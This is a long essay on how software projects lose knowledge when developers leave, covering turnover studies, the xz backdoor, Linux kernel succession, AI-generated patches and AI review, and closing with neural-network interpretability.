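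The surviving projects had fewer developers at the time of the loss, with a median of 32 compared with 47 for those that didn't survive. They were also younger, at three years compared with four. Avelino and colleagues suggest that older projects may have been more complete, or may have failed to attract new developers.

They also surveyed the people who had taken over, and 33 replied. About half (17) said they got involved because they used the program themselves. When asked what had helped, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners, while only two mentioned clean, well-designed code. The most common obstacles were lack of time (seven people) and lack of access to the main repository (five). Only three mentioned lack of experience. These answers support the view that people can relearn code when they have a reason to, but the survey didn't include anyone who tried to understand an abandoned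 project and gave up.

### Measuring lost knowledge as a financial risk

Large projects seldom lose all their key developers at once, but they lose some knowledge all the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) measured these smaller losses for Google's Chrome browser and a telephone system made by Avaya. It adapted its measures from banking, where risk managers estimate how much an investment could lose in an unusually bad period.

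The knowledge loss for a quarter is the number of files that become abandoned during it. A file is abandoned once people who have left were the last to change at least 90 per cent of its lines, a rule taken from Rigby's truck factor method. The researchers treated a developer as having left after their last commit, and ignored the most recent year of commits so that they wouldn't mistake a short break for a departure.

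Suppose Ana wrote 150 lines of a 200-line file, Ben wrote 35 and Carla wrote 15. When Ana leaves, 75 per cent of the lines are abandoned, which is too few for the file to count as abandoned. When Ben leaves too, the figure rises to 92.5 per cent (185 ÷ 200), and the file counts as abandoned and adds one to that quarter's loss, even though Carla still works there. If Carla then changes six of Ana's lines, the figure falls to 89.5 per cent and the file no longer counts as abandoned. The figure is the same whether Carla learned the whole file to make that change or only renamed something in six places.

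Repeating this for every quarter shows how losses vary over time. Besides the average, Rigby and colleagues calculated two figures for the bad quarters:

- Knowledge at risk is the loss that a project reaches or exceeds in only 5 per cent of quarters.
- Expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 5 per cent.

At Avaya the average loss was 209 files per quarter, but the knowledge at risk was 642 and the expected shortfall was 797, nearly four times the average. A manager who planned for the average loss would be badly unprepared for a bad quarter. However, the researchers had only eight quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chrome. The worst 5 per cent of even 17 quarters is less than one quarter, so they had to fit a smooth curve to the observed losses and read the extreme values from it.

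Rigby and colleagues then used simulations to examine what would have happened if different people had left. For each quarter, they kept the number of departures the same but chose the people at random, drawing separately from the core developers, who together had done 80 per cent of the work, and from everyone else. Over 1,000 repetitions, the simulated losses were generally larger than the real one, which suggests that the people who know the most code are less likely than their colleagues to leave. This is one reason the researchers think simple truck factor estimates exaggerate the danger.

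### Choosing a successor in advance

Rigby and colleagues also tried to predict who would take over each abandoned file. They used a modified version of Cataldo and colleagues' matrices, which record who has worked on which files and which files tend to change together. If Ana's abandoned file has often changed together with a file of Ben's, and rarely with one of Carla's, Ben is the better candidate because he has probably already had to learn something about Ana's file.

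The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the person they chose later changed the file, which happened 48 per cent of the time at Avaya and 34 per cent at Chrome. They calculated that having successors reduces the expected loss by as much as 15 per cent. Wilson's (2021) review of the study, *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, gives a reduction of about 25 per cent in the median loss. Both reductions are estimates from historical records, and neither project named successors in advance to see whether it helped.

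The people who took over files were mostly experienced. According to Wilson, 81 per cent of them at Avaya and 54 per cent at Chrome had been on the project for at least a year. Newcomers in their first quarter took over only 16 per cent of the files at Chrome. Hiring someone new is therefore unlikely to replace the lost knowledge immediately, and the extra work falls on people who already have files of their own. *The impact of knowledge loss on software projects*, a dissertation that covers some of the same research, reports that experienced developers in an old system also took on inactive files.

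### Losses in the Linux kernel and seven other projects

Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* repeated the analysis in 2017 on Chromium (the open-source version of Chrome) and seven other open-source projects. The table gives the number of files abandoned per quarter.

| Project | Median | Average | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
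| Linux | 233 | 297 | 577 | 1,218 |
| Chromium | 194 | 268 | 682 | 700 |
| Kodi (media player) | 76 | 134 | 397 | 1,069 |
| TrinityCore (game server software) | 23 | 66 | 177 | 298 |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 9 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Apereo CAS (login service) | 0 | 9 | 41 | 103 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 0 | 6 | 25 | 65 |
| Assimp (3D model library) | 1 | 4 | 11 | 25 |

In most of the projects, bad quarters were far worse than average ones. The expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 times the average loss at GitLab, the youngest project, to 11.4 times at Apereo CAS. To check that a few odd quarters hadn't produced this result, Nassif and Robillard repeated the calculation for two-week periods, which gave them 183 measurements for Linux instead of 27. The kernel lost an average of 57 files every two weeks, and 382 in the worst 5 per cent of periods.

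These losses are small for a project of the kernel's size. The average quarterly loss was less than 1 per cent of the roughly 35,000 files in the copy studied, and even the expected shortfall was about 3.5 per cent. But the losses build up unless someone takes over the files or deletes them. In every project except Apereo CAS, at least 25 per cent of abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more, and in five of the eight projects more than half did. In Linux, the abandoned files were scattered across many directories, and a few directories were almost entirely abandoned.

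A file can stay abandoned because everybody is afraid to touch it, or because it works and nobody needs to change it. The method can't distinguish the two, and for an old driver the second explanation is often more likely. But anyone who has to fix a security flaw in such a file will first need to read the code to understand it.

In the other projects, the simulations tended to overestimate the real losses, as Rigby and colleagues had found. For Linux they were about right on average, which is worrying because it gives no sign that the kernel's most heavily involved developers were less likely to leave than others in the same group. Nassif and Robillard couldn't explain the difference.

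Their figures for Linux omit some of its most important code. To exclude software copied from other projects, they ignored any directory with a name such as "include" or "lib". In the kernel, those directories hold definitions and routines that many subsystems share. They also treated anyone who had stopped committing as gone, including people who had moved on to reviewing. Their method would also miss the change when a maintainer keeps writing code but reviews less, as Lorenzo Stoakes has done in memory management.

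### How developers recreate what they have lost

For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies. Seventeen worked in the software maintenance department of a multinational. The interviewees described 41 situations in which they lost knowledge because someone left. These were more varied than the single scenario behind the truck factor, in which someone suddenly disappears.

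| How departures differ | More knowledge lost | Less knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete or partial | A colleague had died, or nobody knew how to reach them | A retired colleague left contact details and wrote down useful points |
| Sudden or anticipated | The only developer of a new function gave two weeks' notice | Before leaving, a developer picked out the relevant changes and explained them |
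| Permanent or temporary | The architect who had developed the software ten years earlier had since moved on | A colleague was on holiday when an unfamiliar request came in |

Developers who had stayed with the company but moved to other teams often remembered nothing about a feature they had built ten years before, and some took weeks to answer an e-mail. At one small company, a client had cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours' work a month, and the developers found they were forgetting things they had never written down. A truck factor based on authorship might not have changed despite this loss of knowledge, because nobody had left.

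The people who remained could usually work out what the code did, given enough time. They read it, ran it step by step, searched old bug reports and asked anyone who might know a little. One developer worked for three or four days, perhaps more than eight hours a day, to locate a problem. Another had to consult several teams and former product owners to correct a single line. One manager's team successfully rebuilt the knowledge, but the manager thought the team had wasted much more time than it would have with the expert there from the start.

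The intended behaviour was harder to recover. If a customer complains that a program rounds a figure the wrong way, for example, the code shows that it rounds down but not whether the designer meant it to. Robillard's interviewees at the multinational often had to decide whether a customer had found a fault or had misunderstood the program, and sometimes only the original designer could tell them.

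Documentation sometimes replaced the expert, but more often it was missing, out of date or too general. In one case, staff had deleted recordings of the departing developer's explanations along with the rest of that person's files. One developer said they sometimes had to ask an expert where to find the right document. The kernel's public mailing lists and commit descriptions should prevent some of this, because nobody deletes them when a maintainer changes jobs. They are most useful for design questions when the author explained the reasons at the time.

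Robillard asked for examples of lost or scarce knowledge, so the interviews don't show how often a departure does no harm. One of the nine people who commented on a draft saw an advantage in recreating knowledge, because they only truly understood something after working it out themselves. Another found recreating knowledge too stressful and said the effort was rarely appreciated.

### Whether departures lead to more defects

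If successors misunderstand the code, defects should increase after people leave. Audris Mockus found this pattern in a 2010 study of a large telephone switching project at Avaya. According to Aranda's 2011 summary, *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, recent departures were associated with a higher probability that customers would report defects. An influx of newcomers was not, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. Code complexity mattered most, but measures of organisational change still explained more than 20 per cent of the variation in how prone the code was to faults.

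Five years later, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, tried to repeat this with Chrome and got the opposite result. Departures and arrivals were both associated with fewer defects after release. They called this unexpected and noted that Avaya had been experimenting with outsourcing and laying people off at the time of Mockus's study, whereas Chrome was growing quickly.

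That difference could explain much of the disagreement. When a company lays off staff, the remaining developers may also be overworked, demoralised or adjusting to an outside contractor, any of which could cause mistakes, so Mockus's result doesn't isolate the effect of lost knowledge. At a growing project, new people may arrive before the old ones leave, so there is time to hand over the work.

In Chrome, directories with more co-owners had both more departures and more defects, so the researchers divided the number of departures by the number of co-owners. This tends to give directories with many co-owners a low departure score, which may partly explain why high scores went with fewer defects.

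Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, published in 2015, looked at turnover inside five open-source projects. They divided each project into modules and compared two six-month periods before a release. For each module, they sorted the developers into five groups:

- External leavers worked on the module in the first period and left the project before the second.
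- Internal leavers stopped working on the module but stayed with the project.
- External newcomers joined the project in the second period and worked on the module.
- Internal newcomers came to the module from elsewhere in the project.
- Stayers worked on the module in both periods.

The researchers measured each group's activity by the number of lines it had added or deleted, because most people in an open-source project contribute very little. They then read the commits made to each release after it came out and identified 719 bug fixes by hand. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between a group's activity and the density of bug fixes. If an interval includes zero, there may be no relationship.

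| Project | External leavers | External newcomers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular.JS | −0.56 to 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.69 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Ansible | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.21 to 0.68 | −0.15 to 0.76 |
| Jenkins | −0.05 to 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| jQuery | −0.40 to 0.44 | −0.02 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.84 |
| Rails | −0.23 to 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.57 | 0.14 to 0.58 |

In three of the five projects, modules where newcomers to the project had been active needed more bug fixes. The work of people who had left the project showed no clear relationship with bug fixes in any of the five. The results for people moving between modules were hard to interpret.

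Foucault and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that newcomers harm quality. In four of the five projects, modules where long-standing developers had been more active also needed more fixes, so busy modules may have more bugs whoever works on them. The researchers tried to separate the effect of newcomers from the effects of module size and number of contributors, but couldn't get usable results.

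The results also don't show that departures are harmless. With only 23 to 60 modules per project, the ranges are so wide that a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. In Angular.JS, most of the activity by leavers came from one major contributor who had been inactive for the six months before the release, which means that column mainly reflects one person. A departure can also lead to defects when a newcomer takes over the code, and those defects would appear under newcomers.

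| Study | After departures | After arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Mockus, one Avaya project | More defects | No increase |
| Donadelli and colleagues, Chrome | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
| Foucault and colleagues, five open-source projects | No clear relationship | More defects in three projects |

These studies don't support a general rule that code gets worse when people leave. The study that found the clearest harm took place during layoffs, when departures are most likely to be sudden and handovers poor. That fits Robillard's interviews, in which the amount of warning people had mattered a good deal.

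Open-source projects must cope with constant turnover. In the five projects that Foucault and colleagues studied, at least 80 per cent of the developers active in any year had just arrived or were about to leave, and between 8 and 19 per cent of all developers ever stayed from one six-month period to the next. The researchers found that 48 of the 50 most persistent developers, ten from each project, had some financial reason to contribute, such as a job at a company that used the software. If that is typical, a change in a company's plans can remove several experts at once.

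### The removal of Russian maintainers

Government sanctions can also force a project to remove maintainers. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman deleted about a dozen people from the kernel's MAINTAINERS file, most of them with Russian email addresses. In the patch, he cited only "various compliance requirements" and said that they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Torvalds defended the decision and refused to reverse it. Another senior developer, James Bottomley, later explained that US sanctions restricted collaboration with people whose employers were on the government's lists.

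Serge Semin, one of those removed, had worked on drivers for several kinds of controller chip. He still knew those drivers, and the kernel kept his code and its history. But his departure was sudden in Robillard's terms, and other developers had a legal reason to be wary of asking him for help. If a driver had another listed maintainer, that person could carry on. Otherwise, responsibility passed to the maintainers of the larger subsystem, who might never have used the hardware.

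A truck factor calculated that week would have been the same as the week before, because it depends on commits. The MAINTAINERS file did record the loss of responsibility immediately, but not how much knowledge had become unavailable.

### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

Finding a successor can also get a small project into trouble. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year, other unfamiliar accounts complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add a maintainer. Collin replied that health problems had limited his time for the project, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

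Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and began making releases. Two of them, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some Linux computers through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins on a test system took half a second longer than they should. The two releases had mostly reached only test editions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, but the accounts that pressed Collin were probably part of the same plan.

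Jia Tan spent more than two years learning the code and doing real work on it, evidently came to understand it very well, and used that understanding to hide the attack. By the usual standards, the handover had gone well, since a project with one tired maintainer had gained a second who knew the code. It would also have counted as an improvement under the kernel's rule that all code should have at least two maintainers.

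The successors in Avelino and colleagues' survey complained that access to the main repository was hard to get, but xz is an example of why owners should be careful about granting it. The owner who most needs help has the least time to check a volunteer. In a project with a truck factor of 1, the owner who wants to hand over the project is also the only person qualified to review a new maintainer's work, whereas a larger project has other people who can do it.

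### A plan for replacing Torvalds

The kernel relies on one person, Torvalds, to merge all changes into the main repository. On 23 January 2026, Dan Williams, a kernel developer at Intel, posted a short plan for what should happen if Torvalds and anyone else in charge of that repository became unable or unwilling to continue. Williams and Corbet wrote the plan (2026, in *Documentation*) after a discussion at the Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers. Williams described it as "a plan for a plan", and they named the file "conclave", after the meeting at which cardinals elect a pope.

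The plan puts an organiser in charge: whoever ran the last summit or, failing that, the chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. The foundation is the non-profit organisation that supports kernel development. The steps are:

1. Within 72 hours, the organiser opens a discussion with the people invited to the most recent summit and arranges a meeting between them and the board. If there has been no summit for 15 months, the board decides whom to invite.
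2. The meeting considers how to manage the main repository in the way that best serves the long-term health of the project and its community. Those invited may bring in other maintainers.
3. Within two weeks, a representative tells the wider community what will happen next.

The plan doesn't name a successor or require the meeting to choose one within the two weeks. Williams and Corbet point out that other people can do the work, as Kroah-Hartman did in autumn 2018, when he finished the 4.19 release while Torvalds took a break.

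An agreed procedure for choosing a successor deals with the problem that Tim Peters saw in Python, where many people could maintain the code but only van Rossum could settle an argument. The procedure should produce a legitimate successor fairly soon, whose decisions other maintainers have reason to accept. Without it, rival groups of kernel developers might each start their own main repository.

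But the plan replaces Torvalds's authority, not his knowledge. He has spent decades learning whose pull requests he can merge with little checking, which subsystems tend to cause trouble for each other, and why earlier developers rejected ideas that people propose again. Some of this is in the mailing list archives, and the people at the meeting would together know much of it, but his successor would have to learn the rest on the job.

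Torvalds relies on other people for detailed knowledge of drivers, so the kernel would lose much less of that knowledge if he left than if the driver authors who work alone on their files did. When one of those authors leaves, a subsystem maintainer can put a new name in the MAINTAINERS file the same day, but the new maintainer may need months to learn the driver.

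## Whether reviewers can keep up with code written by AI

New maintainers learn a driver largely by reviewing patches to it and asking the authors questions. That works well when a patch takes some effort to write, because someone who has spent weeks on a set of patches can usually explain them. AI tools can now write plausible patches in minutes, and the people who submit these patches may not have read them.

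Suppose a patch takes six hours to write and one hour to review. One full-time reviewer can keep up with six full-time authors. If an AI tool cuts the writing time to ten minutes, it takes six reviewers to keep up with one author.

People who submit AI-generated code may also be less helpful to reviewers. Corbet described a newcomer who sent a large pile of machine-generated patches, presented as filling gaps in the memory management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions and got no answer. Corbet remarked that someone who had produced so many pages would once have cared enough to make at least a minimal attempt to defend them.

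If a sender doesn't answer reviewers' questions, the maintainer at least learns something from the silence. But a sender could instead paste the questions into the AI tool that wrote the patch and return fluent answers without understanding them. Maintainers decide whom to trust partly from these exchanges, so they would overestimate how much they can rely on that person's next patch.

### The largest merge window so far

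In November 2026, Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quoted a count by Phoronix, a Linux news site, of 19,671 commits since version 7.3. Earlier counts, which give some idea of how unusual that is, come from Torvalds's *Linux 6.7-rc1* (2023), Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026) and LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*.

| Version | Commits | What the figure covers |
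|---|---|---|
| 6.7 (2023) | about 15,400 | Merge window, leaving out merge commits |
| 7.0 (April 2026) | 14,251 | Whole development cycle, leaving out merge commits |
| 7.2 (June 2026) | 13,412 | Merge window, leaving out merge commits |
| 7.4 (November 2026) | 19,671 | All commits since 7.3, possibly including merge commits |

A merge commit only joins two lines of history, so the 7.4 figure may be somewhat inflated compared with the others. But the 6.7 figure was inflated too, because it included about 2,800 commits from the history of one new file system. Torvalds also called the first test version of 7.4 the largest ever.

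Phoronix counted 41,605,120 lines in the source tree, nearly twice as many as in 2016. About 31.4 million were code, 5.0 million were comments and 5.2 million were blank. The total is a poor measure of recent growth because Wallen's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* reports a higher Phoronix count for an earlier version. Either developers have since deleted a lot of code or the two counts included different things.

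AI is only one likely reason for the rush. According to *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026), Torvalds noted that people expect 7.4 to be the next long-term release. Developers keep fixing such a release for years, so companies have good reason to get their code into it.

Whatever the cause, somebody has to review the extra patches. If the square-root relationship that Zhou and colleagues found held here, a subsystem that received 50% more work would need about 2.25 times as many maintainers (1.5²). That result was only a correlation, but it suggests that increasing the number of maintainers in proportion to the number of patches won't be enough.

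### Fixes that outpace bug reports

Many of the new patches fix old bugs. In August, TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that AI tools were finding bugs in existing code and people were writing the fixes. Test versions normally contain fewer changes as a release approaches, but the seventh for Linux 7.2 still had more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors. Torvalds called this the "new normal".

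By November the tools seemed to have a larger part in the fixes themselves. Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that "various AI fixes" had driven much of the second test version, and that he would stop repeating this because readers could take it for granted. He also warned against judging by the number of files changed, because much of that number came from Coccinelle, an older tool that makes the same simple edit in many places. He had postponed those edits because he was travelling during the merge window.

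Alexei Starovoitov maintains BPF, which lets users load small programs into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. He said that fixes for BPF were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought this "sounds lovely if true", but he didn't think most other areas had reached that point and told readers not to expect it soon. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes a more optimistic summary from The Register, that the worst may be over.

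If Starovoitov is right, the backlog of BPF bugs is shrinking, as one would hope if AI is clearing up old mistakes instead of just adding work. But BPF may be unusually well placed. Torvalds's message lists 40 commits by Starovoitov, 12 of them changes to tests. It doesn't identify which ones involved AI, but Starovoitov has known the code for years and can tell a good fix from a bad one. An old driver with no active maintainer may attract just as many reports and have nobody who knows the code that well.

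### What Lorenzo Stoakes gave up

On 10 November, two days after Torvalds's message, Lorenzo Stoakes posted four patches to the kernel mailing list that removed Stoakes as a reviewer from several parts of memory management. In the announcement, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, Stoakes said the volume of AI-generated patches left too little time to review generally, "except in those areas I maintain", and apologised for needing a more manageable inbox.

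Stoakes stepped down as a reviewer for core memory management, reclaim (which frees memory when the computer runs short), the related Rust code and miscellaneous files, according to Goodtech's French report *Noyau Linux*. He remained a maintainer elsewhere, although the report's headline, which has him slamming the door, implies a broader departure.

Stoakes estimated that careless AI output, or "slop", was "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. This is one overworked reviewer's impression, and nobody has counted how much of the code is slop. But Goodtech reports that other memory management developers, including Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, supported Stoakes, and several agreed the workload was no longer sustainable.

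The loss matters more in memory management than it would in most drivers because so few newcomers join the subsystem. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who has led the subsystem for many years, had said in the spring that he was getting ready to step down. But in September someone proposed adding Baoquan He and Baolin Wang as reviewers to a memory management entry in the MAINTAINERS file, in a patch preserved in syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026).

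### Whether machine-written fixes killed the VME driver

VME is a 1981 standard for connecting circuit boards, mostly in industrial equipment. At the end of November, SIGINT (2026), an account that posts Linux news, relayed a Phoronix report that maintainers were removing the kernel's remaining VME driver code because language models kept producing unsolicited "fixes" for it.

Messages from the summer support part of this story. On 12 June a developer had already proposed deleting the driver, saying it was obsolete and had no maintainer. The proposal didn't mention AI. Kroah-Hartman asked whether the developer was sure nobody used the driver, and complained that the patch hadn't been test-built.

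Later that month Yousef Alhouseen sent a fix for the same driver. Dan Carpenter, a reviewer, pointed out that it mixed two separate repairs. Alhouseen agreed, withdrew it, and said he had no VME hardware and had run only two checks, neither of which runs the driver. He didn't say whether he had used AI. People sent patches like this long before language models, and a reviewer has to do the same work whether or not AI wrote them.

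At least one of the fixes was useful. Tautschnig's *[PATCH v2] staging* corrected a bug that let a program write past the end of the driver's memory buffer. He found the bug with software that analyses code by fixed rules, then reproduced it using a simulated VME device.

The reported reason for the removal is plausible, but these messages don't establish how many of the fixes AI wrote. Deleting the driver would be sensible if it has no users, since that would end both the bugs and the patches. If a factory still depends on it, the factory's owner will have to stay on an old kernel or maintain the driver privately. AI has made unmaintained code more work to keep in the kernel, because people are now unlikely to leave it alone.

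### Who signs for AI-written code

The kernel's rules allow contributors to use AI, but make a person responsible for the result. An AI tool may not add a "Signed-off-by" tag, because only a human can make the legal statement it contains. The person submitting the patch must review all the generated code, make sure its licence is compatible, and add their own tag. Under separate guidelines on generated content, contributors should understand everything they submit and be prepared to answer reviewers. A maintainer may treat such a patch like any other, ask for extra testing, or reject it outright.

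The rules also introduced an "Assisted-by" tag to name the tool and model. On 9 October 2026 Sasha Levin posted a patch that would end the requirement to include the tag. Posch (2026) writes only that the change "seems certain to proceed", although the article's headline, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, implies that it is complete.

The case for dropping the tag is reasonable. Reviewers can't check it, so it mostly identifies contributors who are honest about using AI, and it conveys less as more people use AI for ordinary work. But without it, researchers will have no easy way to compare patches written with AI and patches written by hand, because the commit history will contain only the name of the person who signed.

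That signature ensures there is someone to blame if the code turns out to be stolen or broken, but not that the person understands it. Maintainers can find out by asking, but they are short of time.

### AI reviewers

If AI produces more patches than people can read, it might also help review them. The best-known tool for this is Sashiko, which reviews patches sent to kernel mailing lists. Roman Gushchin, the Google engineer who announced it in March 2026, tested it on 1,000 recent changes that had introduced bugs, and said it found 53 per cent of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed all of them, partly because of how he chose the sample, since a bug caught in review never becomes a commit that needs fixing. Still, catching half of the bugs that people miss is very useful, if the false alarms don't take up more time than the tool saves.

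Some developers objected to having their work reviewed this way. Torvalds replied in July that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that AI was a clearly useful tool (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). In October he posted a patch he had written with AI help (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*). The patch made one artificial test run 23 times as fast.

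Posch reports that Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, announced in August that he had secured a budget for AI review. The developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out faults that one model has reported wrongly. This should help when the models make different mistakes, but it will help less if they make the same mistake about how the kernel works.

Other tools handle smaller jobs. When Dave Hansen corrected a MAINTAINERS entry whose e-mail was bouncing, a bot running Anthropic's Claude Code posted the review below about seven hours later Hansen (2026), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS*. It found no problems and called the patch "Reviewed-by worthy as-is", but left a possible conflict between repositories to the maintainer. syzbot, which tests the kernel with large numbers of generated inputs, uses an AI agent to decide which patches are worth testing. It skipped the patch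 that added memory management reviewers, which contained no code to run.

AI review tools also need maintainers. DPDK, a project for processing network traffic quickly, has its own AI review scripts, and Hemminger (2026), in *[PATCH v11 6/6] MAINTAINERS*, proposed an entry in the project's MAINTAINERS file that puts two people in charge of them.

AI review could leave the kernel with fewer bugs and still reduce the number of people who understand it. Vetter valued review because it meant at least two people would know a piece of code. If one AI tool writes a patch, another approves it and a busy maintainer accepts it after a glance, there may be no one who knows the code. The danger is smaller if the maintainer uses the AI review to find routine mistakes and spends the time saved on the design.

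### What programmers learn from code they write with AI

Controlled experiments give some idea of how much an author learns. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, who knew Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They randomly assigned the programmers to complete two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

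The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, which is the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who handed over the whole task, or repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors, did badly, while those who asked it to explain concepts or questioned it about code it had just written did much better. But each group was very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions may simply have been better programmers.

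The experiment studied people learning something new, so it is more relevant to a newcomer sending a first driver patch than to Starovoitov fixing BPF. The assistant was also a chat program, which required more involvement from the user than a current AI agent that can finish a change unaided. A developer using an agent could easily learn less.

*Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (Qiao, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 18 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar existing program, both with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, the students worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their understanding of the program did not measurably change, though a study of 18 people could miss a moderate difference. This is worrying for maintainers because a patch that passes its tests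 is now weaker evidence that its author knows the surrounding code.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easily developers can take over code that someone else wrote with AI. The study had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. New participants then extended that code without AI. They took about as long with either kind of code, so the AI-assisted code wasn't noticeably harder to take over.

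These results are reasonably compatible. An author who relies heavily on AI may know less about the code, but the code isn't necessarily harder for the next person to learn. The main loss is an author who can answer questions about it. However, all three studies used small tasks, and none involved the kernel's central code, where a change can depend on assumptions in a dozen other files.

### Ownership when the author didn't write the code

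Ownership measures count AI-written commits like any others. If Ana creates a file with an AI tool and then submits 20 more AI-written changes without reading them, her degree of authorship is 7.67 (3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 20), the same as if she had written every line herself.

Cury and Avelino's simulation was an early attempt to correct this by deducting lines copied from ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin's quiz suggests that giving no credit for such lines is too harsh on average, since the AI group answered half the questions correctly, though some of those answers may have come from prior programming knowledge. It may be about right for people who delegate everything. A fixed deduction can't distinguish these people from other AI users, and if the tag disappears, the kernel's history won't show who used AI at all.

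A quiz tests understanding directly. Nobody could write one for every file in the kernel, but a subsystem maintainer could ask a prospective driver maintainer to predict, without AI, what a few proposed changes would break.

AI may also make losing an author less serious. An AI tool can read a driver and its commit history in minutes, explain what each function does, and suggest where to look. A developer can check much of the explanation by running the code. This could be the first help in years for people working on the thousands of old kernel files whose authors have left.

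AI is less help with what the designer intended, which it can recover only if somebody wrote it down. A new patch written mostly by AI may have a design that nobody had a reason for. The contributor can ask the AI for a reason to put in the patch description, and it will probably sound convincing, but a maintainer who reads it ten years later can't know whether it had anything to do with why the code was written that way.

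## What divided understanding implies for the interpretability of frontier AI models

A trained AI model normally has no author who can explain its details. Developers choose the model's general structure and the examples it learns from. A training program then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model gives good answers. Nobody describes each change, and nobody can explain from memory why a particular parameter has its value.

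Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron calculates a number, its activity, from the activity of earlier neurons. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Some researchers hope to explain even the largest models completely this way. Such an explanation would be too large for one person to hold in their head, but the same is true of a full understanding of Linux.

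### Reverse engineering without source code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, compared neural networks with compiled programs. Compiling turns source code into instructions for a processor, and usually discards the comments and the names programmers gave to variables and functions. A reverse engineer tries to work out from the instructions what the program does.

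| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The program's instructions | The parameters |
| The processor that runs them | The network's architecture |
| The contents of memory | The activity of the neurons |
| A variable | A neuron, or a feature |

The comparison suggests how to deal with the enormous number of possible inputs. A program with 100 yes-or-no settings has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to test. But if the program handles the settings one at a time, its code may be only a few hundred lines long, and a reader can predict the result of any combination. Olah hoped to read a network's parameters in the same way. The largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but he pointed out that people often eventually understand very large compiled programs, including operating systems.

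AI agents can now do much of that work on ordinary programs. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the reverse-engineering challenges in SRE-Bench at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four attempts. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent.

However, a compiled program started out as readable source code. Nobody knows whether a neural network has a readable version. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* calls it an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes that people could understand.

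Olah thought finding a network's variables mattered even more than finding its modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he found the idea of a program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". Researchers have to identify the parts of a network before anyone can divide up the work of understanding them.

### Features and superposition

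Neurons are the obvious candidates. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a car. Others seem to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that each appear to stand for one recognisable thing. A direction is a particular combination of neurons becoming more or less active together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the concept of a feature "central yet elusive". Olah disliked definitions that require people to recognise the thing, because they exclude any feature that humans don't understand. Those features could be the most important ones for safety.

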